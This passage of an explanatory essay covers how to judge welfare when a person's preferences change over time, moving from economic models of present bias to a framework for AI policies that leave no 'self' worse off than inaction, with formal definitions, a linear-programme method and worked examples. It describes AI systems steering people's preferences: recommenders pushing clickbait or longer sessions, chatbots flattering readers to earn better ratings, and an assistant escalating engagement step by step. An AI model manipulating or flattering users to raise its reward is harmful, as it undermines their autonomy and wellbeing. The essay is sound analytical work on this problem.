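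The first self gains because it wants the second to smoke less and save more, and it will pay for that. The third self gains from better health, more savings and the bonus. The second self is harder to make better off, because the licence makes it smoke a little less than it would like. If the tax is small, this loss is negligible and the promise of a small bonus covers it. A tax large enough to cut its smoking substantially would need a bigger bonus, which Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla do not work out.

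Licences have the advantage of being voluntary. Someone without present bias would not pay for one, and neither would a naive smoker. But the buyer's selves can cheat each other. A heavy smoker could buy the licence designed for light smokers, leaving her later self with too little compensation and forcing it to cut down even more. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla would therefore let the later self leave the scheme for a small fee. It would never want to leave a licence that compensated it properly. The later self could also cheat, by keeping the lump sum and dodging the tax, so they propose a fine in the third period.

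Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, considers compensation from the other end of life. The person in his model also lives for three periods, has the same income in each, and can save but not borrow. The person can smoke only in the middle period. Smoking gives a pleasure of 1 then and causes a harm of α in the last period.

Let β be ½, δ be 0.8, α be 1.6 and the interest rate be zero. The middle self smokes because it counts the harm as 0.64, which is less than the pleasure of 1. The earliest self counts the pleasure as 0.4 and the harm as 0.512, so it would prefer a ban. A ban alone would leave the middle self 0.36 worse off, so the middle self would veto it. But suppose the last self also pays the middle self 0.7. The last self is 0.9 better off, since it escapes a harm of 1.6. The middle self counts the last self's payment as a loss of 0.28, so the transfer is worth 0.42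 to it, and it ends up 0.06 better off after the loss from the ban. The earliest self gains as well, so the ban and the payment together pass the unanimity test.

Some such payment exists whenever α is greater than 1 plus the interest rate. Present bias doesn't appear in this condition. A consistently impatient person might want to smoke both when asked in the first period and when asked in the second. Rasmusen's argument would still support a compensated ban, because the last self would have paid for one. This person's choice is not a problem in ordinary economics, so the problem arises only from counting the last self's preferences separately.

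The last self cannot send money back in time, so somebody would have to lend the smoker the money now and collect it later. This makes the assumption about borrowing important. In Rasmusen's model, a person who could borrow freely would have already spent all their future income, and the last self would have nothing to offer. A person who was saving would not want the payment, because they would already be choosing to pass money to later selves. Rasmusen suggests that regulators therefore have a reason, separate from any doubts about self-control, to concentrate on the young and the poor, who often can't borrow.

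He also considers banning smoking whenever the last self could afford the compensation, even if nobody pays it. This is a common standard for policies that affect different people, but it abandons unanimity because the middle self is worse off without the payment.

### A planner whom only the early selves want

In all these cases, restraint or compensation can bring the selves into agreement. Ohdoi and Futagami (2019), in *Welfare Implications of Non-unitary Time Discounting*, describe a conflict that is harder to settle. Their consumers discount different things at different rates but have no special bias towards the present. In the paper's example, a boy agrees to mow the lawn tomorrow for $20 instead of playing football. A day ahead, the money seems more important than the football, but when tomorrow comes he would rather play.

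The main model has two goods, consumption and leisure, and compares a market economy with one in which a planner chooses everybody's saving and working hours. The planner has the same preferences as the consumers and, like them, can't bind its later selves. If people discount leisure more steeply than consumption, every self prefers the planned economy. If they discount consumption more steeply, and the difference is not too large, the early selves prefer the planned economy and all the selves after a certain date prefer the market economy.

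The split comes from saving. Each household saves partly so that its later selves can afford more time off. When all households do this, wages rise and nobody ends up working less, so they have saved more than the planner would have. The early selves are worse off for the extra saving, and the later ones inherit the capital. Yet even a later self who has gained from growing up in the market economy would be better off if the planner took over from that day, with the capital already in place.

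Per Krusell, Burhanettin Kuruşçu and Anthony Smith found in 2002 that with ordinary present bias the market does better than a planner of this kind. We therefore cannot infer from people's inconsistent plans alone whether a well-meaning planner would benefit all their selves, some of them or none. Ohdoi and Futagami obtain their results in a simple economy where capital wears out completely each period, so the exact dividing line between early and late selves may not hold in other economies.

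### Ranking options by choices alone

Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) offers a way to make such comparisons without giving each self a score. They start from the choices a person makes, or would make, under various conditions, such as at different dates or with the options presented differently. One option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Written out, with $C(G)$ for what the person chooses in situation $G$,

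$$x \;P^*\; y \quad\text{if}\quad y \notin C(G) \text{ for every } G \text{ in which } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both available}$$

If the situations differ only in when the consumer chooses, this is a strict version of the unanimity test. A single contrary choice leaves two options unranked, as with the two films on which the naive cinema-goer's selves disagreed.

Caliendo and Findley argue that the time-zero plan is better in this sense than what the selves do alone, because every self would choose it if the choice were always available. The choice is hypothetical, since Friday's self can't choose how much cake to eat on Monday and can only judge which whole week is better.

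Since disagreement is common, a relation this strict will often fail to rank the options. One remedy is to ignore choices that are plainly mistakes. Rasmusen quotes an example from Bernheim and Rangel about American visitors to London, who look left before crossing the road and step in front of traffic coming from the right. They want to cross safely and would thank anyone who pulled them back. But the cinema-goer on the third Saturday knows which films are showing and gets the one they want, so anyone who calls that choice a mistake has to explain why the first Saturday's preference is the correct one.

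### Does the first self deserve its authority?

Caliendo and Findley quote critics of the usual practice of judging welfare by the first self. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer find it odd for a planner to be "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". Ariel Rubinstein called the standard arbitrary and asked why the first self's utility should be the basis for judging welfare. Economists who favour one self don't always choose the same one. Some judge a policy by whichever self is alive when the government adopts it, which Caplin and Leahy called a "dictatorship of the present" in *The Social Discount Rate* (2000).

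The usual defence is that people judge best before temptation arrives. It seems sensible to let someone decide about smoking a year before they could start. Rasmusen accepts this but gives a counterexample. Someone might commit to climbing Everest without oxygen a year from now just to boast about it at a party tonight, because the danger and discomfort are a long way off.

An early self is not necessarily impartial, because it can have its own immediate pleasures at stake. Caliendo and Findley avoid this problem by having nothing happen at time zero, and O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run self is similar. But a self with no present is something economists made up, and using it as the judge means deciding in advance that present bias should not count. Rasmusen thinks this position is reasonable but uncomfortable for economists, who do not normally tell people that their tastes are illegitimate.

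Another reply is that the early plan may be less vulnerable to later objections than it looks. Luttmer and Mariotti (2005) study time-inconsistent consumers who trade with one another. If they all discount the same way, an allocation efficient by their initial preferences is also renegotiation-proof. Later they may all want to consume more immediately, but no new trade could give all of them more.

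Caliendo and Findley reply that once the number of selves passes a threshold, the later ones are better off under the time-zero plan than if left alone, so a planner who imposes it is not sacrificing them to a self that no longer exists. This answers the charge of unfairness well when the same choice keeps recurring, as with the fruit tree. It doesn't help with a single booking at the cinema, or with a tax that starts in old age.

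It is also a weaker answer to the charge of arbitrariness. In the sacrifice example with four payers, if all four must pay, the first self gains 0.5 and the second gains 1.75, ignoring the past. If the first self is exempt and the other three must pay, the first gains 0.75 and the second 0.25. Every self prefers either arrangement to none, but the first self wants the exemption and the second does not. The time-zero self would make all four pay, and unanimity gives no reason to follow its choice rather than the first self's. Caliendo and Findley leave open how many other plans would also benefit every self. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla suggest looking for policies that benefit every self before considering any standard that favours one of them, which at least postpones the choice of which self to favour.

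## A test for AI policies: no self worse off than under inaction

Applying a unanimity test to AI policies requires a model in which the system's actions help determine which selves will exist. Carroll and colleagues built one by extending the *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical description of a task for a system that learns from rewards.

### Situations, selves and transitions

An ordinary Markov decision process has situations, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next situation, and one reward function. The extended version, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

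- a set $S$ of situations, such as the time of day and what is in Alice's fridge
- a set $\Theta$ of selves
- a set $A$ of actions, one of which is doing nothing
- a transition rule $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, which gives the probability that situation $s'$ and self $\theta'$ come next if the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$ while the person is self $\theta$
- a reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ for each self

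At each step, the system's policy selects an action based on the current situation and self. The next situation and self are then drawn at random with the probabilities in $T$, and the process repeats for $H$ steps. A policy can also depend on the number of steps left, since some actions make sense only near the end.

The transition rule represents preference steering. For example, an assistant that soothes Alice's worries changes how she will score the contents of her fridge without changing the contents themselves. Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing the person if it makes any sequence of selves more or less likely than it would be under the inaction policy. Intention is irrelevant, so a policy that acted at random would count as influencing the person if its actions happened to change the person.

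The numbers in $R_\theta$ are whatever the best available method for learning preferences would produce for a person in state of mind θ. The method would have to cover every possible transition, including those the person would live through as a different self, just as January Alice scored June's lunches. The set $\Theta$ includes every self that could arise under some policy, so a self counts even if the policy being judged would never produce it.

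Carroll and colleagues argue that treating the person's state of mind as one more feature of the situation, with a single reward function that depends on it, doesn't settle which self's evaluation to use. If Alice wants salad before a step and a burger after it, the function must still assign one number to that step, and the designer must still decide whose number to use. The obvious choice is the self who is present when the step begins, but this is only one of several options and has serious faults.

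### From "best for every self" to "worse for none"

If a single policy gives every self the highest total it could get, there is little to argue about. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no such policy exists, that is, when no π satisfies

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} EU_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Whether a case is ambiguous depends only on which policy each self ranks first. If two selves disagree only about the order of the top two policies, the case is still ambiguous, so we should expect ambiguity in nearly every case where preferences change.

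Carroll and colleagues respond by asking for less. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy. This is the unanimity test with inaction as the baseline. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal satisfies "individual rationality" if nobody in it would do better by walking out. It also extends a condition that Pettigrew proposed for nudges, that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

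Inaction always passes the test, so *ParetoUD* adds an efficiency requirement by selecting a UD policy on which no other UD policy is a Pareto improvement. Comparing it with all policies would give the same result. Any Pareto improvement on a UD policy leaves every self at least as well off as under that policy, and therefore at least as well off as under inaction, so it is also UD.

### Taylor's two careers

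Carroll and colleagues illustrate the test with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The example has only one step, in which an AI system can either persuade Taylor to take up one of the careers or do nothing. Stuck Taylor would be equally happy with either career. Taylor the cook prefers cooking, Taylor the teacher prefers teaching, and all three selves think staying stuck is the worst outcome. The scores below are invented to fit this description.

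| Policy | Stuck Taylor | Taylor the cook | Taylor the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade Taylor to cook | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Persuade Taylor to teach | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The case is normatively ambiguous because the cook and the teacher have different favourites. Persuading Taylor to cook and persuading Taylor to teach are both UD, and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so both are ParetoUD. Doing nothing is UD but not ParetoUD, since every self would prefer either career. In general, inaction always satisfies UD because it ties with itself, but it fails ParetoUD whenever some policy benefits one self and harms none. Kanwal and Tran miss this distinction when they write that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD.

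The three selves cannot all come to exist. If the system persuades Taylor to cook, Taylor will never become the teacher. The test still counts the score of 2 that the teacher would give Taylor's life as a cook, and the policy would fail if that score were −1.

ParetoUD leaves the choice of career open. Carroll and colleagues break ties arbitrarily. They suggest that later work could share the gains over inaction fairly by using *social choice functions*, which turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) applies several such rules to policies, including approval voting and the Borda count, which awards points for an option's place in each voter's ranking. A vote among Taylor's selves would tie, because the cook and the teacher prefer opposite careers and stuck Taylor has no preference. Adding the scores favours cooking by 17 to 16, but a small change in one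 self's scale would reverse that.

The test sets a minimum for each self, but whoever controls the system can still choose among all the policies that meet it, and this arbitrary choice can have large consequences. For example, a catering company that supplied the assistant could have it persuade every Taylor to cook, and no self would be worse off than under inaction.

### Finding a policy in a small model

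Carroll and colleagues do not provide an algorithm for ParetoUD. But if the model is small and we know all its probabilities and scores, we can find a ParetoUD policy with a standard planning technique that searches over how often things happen rather than directly over policies.

Let $x_k(s,\eta,a)$ be the probability that, at step $k$, the situation is $s$, the person is self η (eta) and the system takes action $a$. The current self needs its own letter because θ stands for the self doing the scoring. Not every set of probabilities is possible, because what happens at one step limits what can happen at the next. If $P_1(s,\eta)$ is the probability of starting in situation $s$ with self η, the frequencies must satisfy

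$$\sum_a x_1(s,\eta,a) = P_1(s,\eta)$$

$$\sum_a x_{k+1}(s',\eta',a) = \sum_{s,\eta,a} T(s',\eta' \mid s,\eta,a)\; x_k(s,\eta,a)$$

and none of them may be negative. The second equation makes the probability of being somewhere at step $k+1$ equal to the probability of arriving there from step $k$. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the same equations for ordinary situations, and the only change needed is to pair each situation with a self.

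Any frequencies that satisfy these conditions correspond to a policy, which we can recover by division:

$$\pi_k(a \mid s,\eta) = \frac{x_k(s,\eta,a)}{\sum_b x_k(s,\eta,b)}$$

If the denominator is zero, the system never reaches that combination of situation and self, so the policy can prescribe any action there, as *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes.

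Now let $r_\theta(s,\eta,a)$ be the average of $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ over the situations that might follow. The expected total for self θ is

$$EU_\theta = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \sum_{s,\eta,a} x_k(s,\eta,a)\; r_\theta(s,\eta,a)$$

The model fixes every $r_\theta$, so this total is linear in the frequencies. If $B_\theta$ is the total that θ expects under inaction, UD requires $EU_\theta \ge B_\theta$, which is one linear constraint for each self. We then choose a positive weight $w_\theta$ for each self and solve

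$$\max_x \; \sum_\theta w_\theta \,\big(EU_\theta - B_\theta\big)$$

subject to all of these constraints. This is a *linear programme*, a type of problem that ordinary software can solve with many thousands of variables. It always has a solution, because inaction satisfies the constraints and the totals in a finite model cannot grow without limit.

The solution is UD because the constraints require it. It is also efficient. If another policy were better for at least one self and worse for none, it would also be UD, and its weighted sum of gains would be higher because every weight is positive. No such policy exists, because the solution has the highest sum of any UD policy. The argument would fail if a self's weight were zero, because an improvement for that self alone would not change the sum.

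### Two evenings of guitar practice

Suppose an assistant plans two evenings for someone learning the guitar. Each evening it can suggest scales, songs or nothing. The learner starts as a casual player, and an evening of scales makes them a serious player from then on. Both selves score an evening without practice at 0.

| | Evening of scales | Evening of songs |
|---|---|---|
| Casual self | −2 | 3 |
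| Serious self | 5 | −1 |

If $m$ is the expected number of evenings of scales and $n$ the expected number of evenings of songs, the casual self gains $-2m + 3n$ relative to inaction and the serious self gains $5m - n$. Two evenings of scales would leave the casual self at −4, and two evenings of songs would leave the serious self at −2, so both plans fail the test. One evening of each passes, because the casual self gains 1 and the serious self gains 4.

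With equal weights, the linear programme's solution has a slightly higher sum. It averages 1.2 evenings of scales and 0.8 of songs, so the casual self gains nothing and the serious self gains 5.2. The assistant could carry this out by suggesting scales on the first evening and choosing at random on the second, with an 80% chance of songs.

If we double the casual self's weight, the solution changes to a third of an evening of scales and one and two-thirds evenings of songs. The casual self then gains about 4.3 and the serious self gains nothing. Both solutions are ParetoUD. With a plain weighted sum, a bad choice of weights could leave either self worse off than under inaction. The constraints prevent this, but the weights can still give all the gains to one self.

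Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, study systems with several long-run costs. They prove that any decision rule, not only a weighted sum, will select an efficient policy if it always favours improving one objective without worsening the others.

Multiplying the gains is one such rule, as long as it compares only policies under which every self gains something. It also avoids the problem of scale, because doubling one self's scores doubles the product for every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. In the guitar example it selects about 0.77 evenings of scales and 1.23 of songs, with gains of about 2.2 for the casual self and 2.6 for the serious self. The rule gives each self's gain equal weight in the product, which may or may not be fair to the selves.

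Different policies can also produce the same gains with different amounts of steering. If the assistant suggests scales first, the learner is certain to be a serious player on the second evening. The assistant could instead choose at random on the first evening, with an 80% chance of songs, and always suggest scales on the second. The expected numbers of evenings are still 1.2 and 0.8, so both selves give the plan the same totals as before. But the chance that the learner is a serious player on the second evening falls to 20%. Both plans score equally well in the linear programme.

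### Passing by lottery

Other problems can also require random choices. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that the best policy may have to be random when it must respect limits on several totals.

A lottery can pass the test even when none of its options would. In the earlier example, refusing all fast food raised earlier Alice's score by 6 points and lowered later Alice's by 30. Suppose that ordering it without comment would lower earlier Alice's score by 2 and raise later Alice's by 40, and that healthier versions are unavailable. Both policies fail, but tossing a coin between them gives earlier Alice an average gain of 2 and later Alice an average gain of 5, so the coin toss passes.

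However the coin lands, one Alice ends up worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. The test allows this because it only requires each self's expected total to be at least as high as under inaction. A designer could exclude random policies, but the problem would then no longer be a linear programme and would generally be much harder to solve.

### Why the calculation does not scale easily

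Carroll and colleagues expect ParetoUD and final reward to be the hardest to optimise of the eight objectives they compare. They do not analyse why, because they aimed to clarify the problem, and they doubt that many designers would want an objective as cautious as ParetoUD anyway. The linear programme suggests some reasons why ParetoUD would be hard to optimise.

One difficulty in applying this test is the size of the problem, which needs a variable for every combination of step, situation, self and action. Twenty yes-or-no facts about someone's state of mind are enough to define more than a million selves, each with its own constraint.

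Real AI systems also use large neural networks as policies, and expected reward is not linear in a network's settings. A developer could try to replace the constraints with a single reward that gives extra weight to any self below its baseline. In the guitar example, raising the casual self's weight from 1 to 1.2 makes an evening of scales and an evening of songs equally valuable, at 2.6 each. But training on that reward would not favor the right mixture over two evenings of scales, which fail the test.

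Carroll and colleagues also write ParetoUD as a single score to maximise. A policy earns one point for each self that does at least as well as under inaction, and one more if it is efficient. Some policy can always earn every point, but the score changes only in jumps, so it would often stay the same while a learning method improved a policy in small steps.

The calculation also assumes that we know how likely each action is to change the person. If we are unsure, we might look for the policy with the largest improvement over the baseline in the worst plausible case. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) reports that Petrik and colleagues proved in 2016 that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their result applies even when there is only one reward function.

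*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) offers a more practical standard for systems that learn from past data. It looks for a policy that, with high probability, does at least as well as a baseline on every objective, within a small margin of error. The user chooses the margin and the acceptable risk. If we treat each self's total as an objective, this standard requires only that, with high probability, no self is much worse off than under the baseline.

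Even this test needs data about each self. People usually give feedback on an event based on their state of mind at the time, and Carroll and colleagues note that a system trained on such feedback never learns how another self would score it. For example, Taylor the cook can rate a day in the kitchen, but the system has no rating of that day from Taylor the teacher.

### Seven other objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare ParetoUD with seven other objectives that an AI system might maximise. These differ mainly in which self scores each step.

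| Objective | Who scores what | Steering it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present at each step scores that step | Towards selves that give high scores |
| Final reward | The last self scores every step | Towards a last self who approves of whatever happened |
| Initial reward | The first self scores every step | Keeping the person as they are, or changing them if that serves the first self's goals |
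| Natural-shifts reward | The selves expected under inaction score each step | Any change that brings about what those selves want |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the policy must leave the probabilities of all sequences of selves as they are under inaction | None, including changes that would help the person |
| Myopic reward | The present self scores the next step only | Changes that pay off immediately |
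| Privileged reward | One self chosen by the designer scores every step | Any change that serves that self's goals |

Each of these objectives can produce a policy that is not UD. For example, real-time and final reward both favour turning a man into a conspiracy theorist because he would then enjoy the conspiracy theories.

Companies already train some systems on roughly these two objectives. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is close to maximising real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Chatbot developers often use ratings that people give after reading an answer, which resembles final reward, since an answer can earn a good rating by changing the reader's mind. Carroll and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for why chatbots flatter people. But chatbot training looks more like myopic reward if a whole answer counts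 as one step, instead of each word or part of a word. Without several simplifying assumptions, the learned reward would be an unplanned mixture of judgements from different people in different states of mind.

Real-time reward can favour steering more strongly over longer periods. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases with two selves, no chance events and an irreversible change. If the changed self can receive a higher average reward per step than the original self ever could, every optimal policy makes the change once the period is long enough, because the reward lost in making the change is fixed while the gains keep growing.

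Shortening the period does not reliably solve the problem. In another example, readers enjoy clickbait more than ordinary news in the moment, but it leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. Myopic reward therefore favours clickbait, while real-time reward over several steps favours news until the last step and then clickbait, because no later disappointment is left to count.

A system can also plan ahead without its designers intending it. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that picks one video at a time, choosing whichever it predicts will lead to the longest session. If its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system designed to plan the whole session.

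Initial reward seems safer because the system gains nothing by making later selves easier to please. Carroll and colleagues test this idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will not pursue it unless his AI assistant encourages him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score each step at −10.

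Initial reward still favours encouraging Derek throughout, because it uses the ambitious Derek's preferences to score every year, including those he spends as an unhappy poet. Natural-shifts reward gives the same answer, since Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant. So does privileged reward if the designer has chosen the ambitious Derek as the judge. Under all three objectives, the assistant turns Derek into someone who objects to what it is doing, but gives his new preferences no weight. Under ParetoUD, the assistant leaves him alone because the unhappy poet would be worse off, but Derek then never gets to pursue his greatest ambition.

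Only constrained real-time reward prevents all steering. Carroll and colleagues object that some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, are meant mainly to change people. ParetoUD permits such changes if every self prefers the result to inaction.

### Steering that both selves would reject

Real-time reward can also favour steering when the selves do not disagree. Carroll and colleagues give an example with an original self and an influenced self. If the system steers, the person is the influenced self at the next step, and if it does nothing, the person is the original self. The selves score the two actions as follows.

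| | Do nothing | Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced self | 25 | 20 |

Both selves prefer that the system do nothing at every step, so the case is not normatively ambiguous. But the influenced self gives higher scores to everything, and real-time reward counts only the scores of whichever self is present. Over four steps, starting with the original self, the totals are:

| Policy | Original self's total | Influenced self's total | Real-time reward |
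|---|---|---|---|
| Never steer | 20 | 100 | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 |
| Steer three times, then do nothing | 5 | 85 | 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65 |

Steering leaves each self 15 points worse off by its own evaluation, but it more than triples the real-time reward. It is optimal at every step except the last, when there is no later score to raise. Any policy that might steer fails UD, because each act of steering lowers both totals by 5 points.

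Someone could defend real-time reward by arguing that the influenced self is happier. That self scores doing nothing at 25, whereas the original self scores it at 5, so perhaps the system should create the influenced self. Carroll and colleagues reply that the person should make this comparison, and that both selves already score steering lower than doing nothing. The reply is reasonable here because steering always produces the influenced self, so each self's score for steering can include its opinion of the change.

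The defence also depends on the overall level of a self's scores, which its preferences don't determine. If we subtract 20 from both of the influenced self's scores, they become 5 and 0. That self still ranks every policy as before and prefers doing nothing by the same margin, but real-time reward no longer favours steering. Many AI systems learn reward functions from people's choices between options, which can reveal the difference between two scores but not their overall level. A number that nobody had measured would then determine whether a system that maximised real-time reward steered this person. UD's result is the same with or without the subtraction, because it lowers the totals for the policy and for inaction equally.

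## Which selves count, and what counts as doing nothing

Anyone applying the unanimity test first has to choose which selves to count and which baseline to use, and the scores don't determine either choice. Changing the selves counted or the baseline can reverse the verdict even if the person, the assistant and every self's opinions stay the same.

### Who goes on the list

The shortest list of selves that count contains only the present self. Mitrouchev and Buonomo call this the present rule and connect it with the economists' principle that consumers are the best judges of their own good. In one of Pettigrew's examples, if Erik pays an extra £50 into his pension this month, the scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. Under the present rule, an assistant may sign him up without considering what he will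 want at ninety, when he would have to go on the rides.

Letting every self vote causes other difficulties. Mitrouchev and Buonomo imagine a life of 100 selves, of whom 51 prefer A to B and 49 prefer B to A. They point out that the 51 may all be short-sighted, and that we have no reason to assume the selves should have equal weight. The result also depends on how finely we divide the life, since if we cut each of the 49 selves in two, they outvote the 51. Unanimity doesn't have this problem, because a copy of a self raises no new objection. But a single self with a new opinion can block a policy that all the others like, so the result depends heavily on which kinds of self we admit.

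Carroll and colleagues count every self that some available policy could produce, and call these selves *reachable*. Which selves count therefore depends on what the system could do, whatever anyone intends it to do. Suppose an update enables Taylor's assistant to persuade Taylor to enter a monastery, and Taylor the monk would score either career one point below staying stuck. Persuading Taylor to cook passes the test before the update and fails it afterward, even though nobody plans to use the new ability. More capable systems can reach more selves, so removing an ability can make some helpful policies acceptable again.

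We could instead count only the selves who would exist under the policy we are judging. The monk then has no say over cooking. But different policies are now judged by different sets of selves. Stuck Taylor is indifferent between cooking and teaching, so each career is a Pareto improvement on the other when judged by the selves who would exist if Taylor pursued it. A system could also get a policy approved by preventing the selves who would object from existing. It gains nothing by doing this if we count every reachable self.

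Nobody could list all of a real person's possible future selves. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) observes that there may be infinitely many, depending on the person's choices and on chance. She proposes protecting what any of them would need to pursue their aims, such as health, an adequate education, an income and basic freedoms. For example, a young athlete may train to become a professional if she also gets an education that would let a later self leave sport. This rule doesn't require predicting anyone's preferences, but it wouldn't help Taylor choose between two careers that protect these things equally well.

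### What one more self changes

Carroll and colleagues note that adding a self makes the UD half of ParetoUD harder to satisfy, because one more self must do at least as well as under inaction. But it makes the efficiency half easier to satisfy, because a rival policy must be at least as good for one more self before it counts as a Pareto improvement.

The point about efficiency has an exception when selves are indifferent. In the earlier scores, stuck Taylor values both careers at 5, so if only that self counts, both are efficient. If we add Taylor the cook, who scores cooking at 10 and teaching at 3, teaching is no longer efficient, because cooking is better for one self and worse for neither. Adding Taylor the teacher makes teaching efficient again.

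Some philosophers would rather consult an idealized self that nobody ever becomes. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that we judge things as an ideal observer would, who he thought must be omniscient. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues leave such unreachable selves out of their analysis, partly because including them would require more value judgements.

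If we added a perfectly wise Taylor to the list, that self could object to a policy but could not override the monk's veto. Someone who thinks the wise self should decide has to replace the list with that self alone, which is the privileged reward objective, and then defend the choice of judge. There is also no obvious place to stop adding imaginary selves, since we can imagine someone who would hate almost any policy.

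### The poet's veto

The example of Derek and his poetry, which Carroll and colleagues call the Writer's Curse, shows how much can depend on one entry in the list. As before, the unhappy poet scores each step at −10. Suppose each step is a year, the ambitious Derek scores each year of poetry at +10, and both score a year without poetry at 0. The table shows the totals over ten years.

| Policy | Ambitious Derek | Derek the poet | If only ambitious Derek counts | If both count |
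|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | UD but not efficient | UD and efficient |
| Encourage him every year | 100 | −100 | UD and efficient | Efficient but not UD |

Adding the poet to the list changes the ParetoUD policy from constant encouragement to none. The sizes of the scores don't matter. If the ambitious Derek valued each year of poetry at a million points and the poet disliked it by a hundredth of a point, the poet would still block encouragement. The poet would also block encouraging Derek for only one year, or only if a coin landed heads, because any chance of a year of poetry lowers the poet's expected total.

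This veto belongs to the poet, who will exist only if the assistant acts. This raises the *non-identity problem*, which in its usual form is the problem of how an act can wrong a person who would never have existed without it. Viganò includes a version of it among the objections that any account of our duties to future selves must answer.

The puzzle is less severe for Derek than for future generations. He will live through the ten years either way, and the poet's −100 is a forecast of how those years will seem to him if he spends them writing. Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable for an AI system to make someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal that person has given up. They think the right choice is to leave Derek alone rather than encourage him, though they invite readers to disagree.

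But Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. The veto overrides a choice that already took the unhappiness into account, which is hard to reconcile with respect for his autonomy. It also protects the poet but not ambitious Derek, who misses out on 100 points under inaction. The test doesn't count this loss because inaction is the baseline. If Derek were going to write poetry without help, an assistant that talked him out of it would take ambitious Derek from 100 to 0 and fail the test. Including the poet among the selves gives him a vote, but his vote blocks the plan only because Derek would not have written without encouragement.

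Pettigrew's example of Cheragh has the same structure. She has been thinking about a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above the novel's quality and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had. An assistant would fail the test by encouraging her if she would otherwise not write it, or by discouraging her if she would otherwise write it. An assistant that passes the test therefore leaves her with the regret she would have had anyway.

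Consulting fewer selves can produce stranger behaviour. Carroll and colleagues calculate that if the assistant made a new plan every year based only on Derek's current preferences, it would encourage him when he was ambitious and leave him alone once he was an unhappy poet. In their model, his ambition returns when the encouragement stops, so the assistant would start encouraging him again. If only the last self counted, the assistant would encourage Derek until the final year and then stop. His ambition would return, and he would approve of all the poetry, even though it had made him miserable.

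### Desires a person no longer has

In Parfit's original example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the desires changed the other way. Someone's strongest desire when young was to be a poet, but they no longer want to be one. Parfit asked whether the old desire gives them any reason to write poetry today. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence, as when someone wants to swim this evening only if they still feel like it then. But the young person wanted to be a poet whatever they later came to want. Parfit used the case against people who think a rational person should give equal weight to all parts of their life. Few would tell this person to start writing poetry, so those who count future desires now need to explain why past ones don't count.

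According to Viganò, Krister Bykvist holds that a past preference about the present counts only if the person's present preferences sustain it. Viganò agrees that people may abandon the plans of an earlier self whose core principles they no longer share, and thinks carrying out those plans would be inauthentic.

Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost interest in music and the emotional side of life. Friends invite her to join their band on the same day that a university offers her a place to study physics. Suppose she would drift into the band if left alone, and her assistant could help her accept the university place instead. If a unanimity test includes her musician self, that self can block the help that the present Blandine wants. On Bykvist's view, the musician's preference doesn't count because Blandine no longer shares it. A unanimity test that followed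 Bykvist could leave out past selves, since a past self's objection would count only when the present self shared it.

Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, by contrast, a self that Blandine left behind before the assistant arrived counts only if some policy could bring it back. Her musician self has a veto if the assistant could revive her love of music, and otherwise doesn't. Her standing then depends, oddly, on how persuasive the assistant is rather than on how long or how seriously she wanted to be a musician.

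The case for counting a past self is stronger if that self was present when the assistant arrived. Blandine changed her mind on her own, but an assistant may have helped cause later changes, and the people it has changed are poor judges of whether it should have changed them.

### Losing a self one step at a time

Suppose an AI company can offer someone no conversation, a weekly hour of Spanish practice, or companionship every evening. The person starts in January with no conversation. A few months of Spanish practice would change how they rank the options.

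| Self | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Weekly Spanish | Nothing | Every evening |
| March | Every evening | Weekly Spanish | Nothing |
| June | Every evening | Weekly Spanish | Nothing |

The company checks each change with the person's selves just before and after it. The January and March selves both prefer weekly Spanish lessons to nothing, so the company introduces them. The March and June selves both prefer lessons every evening to weekly ones, so the company makes them nightly. Both selves consulted agreed to each change, but the person now has the option that the January self liked least.

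Pettigrew's condition for nudges, which requires approval before and after, would seem to allow both changes if we applied it to each separately. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, Pettigrew has people judge a nudge by their *global* utilities, which give some weight to their values at other times. A March self that gave enough weight to January's values might therefore refuse the second change.

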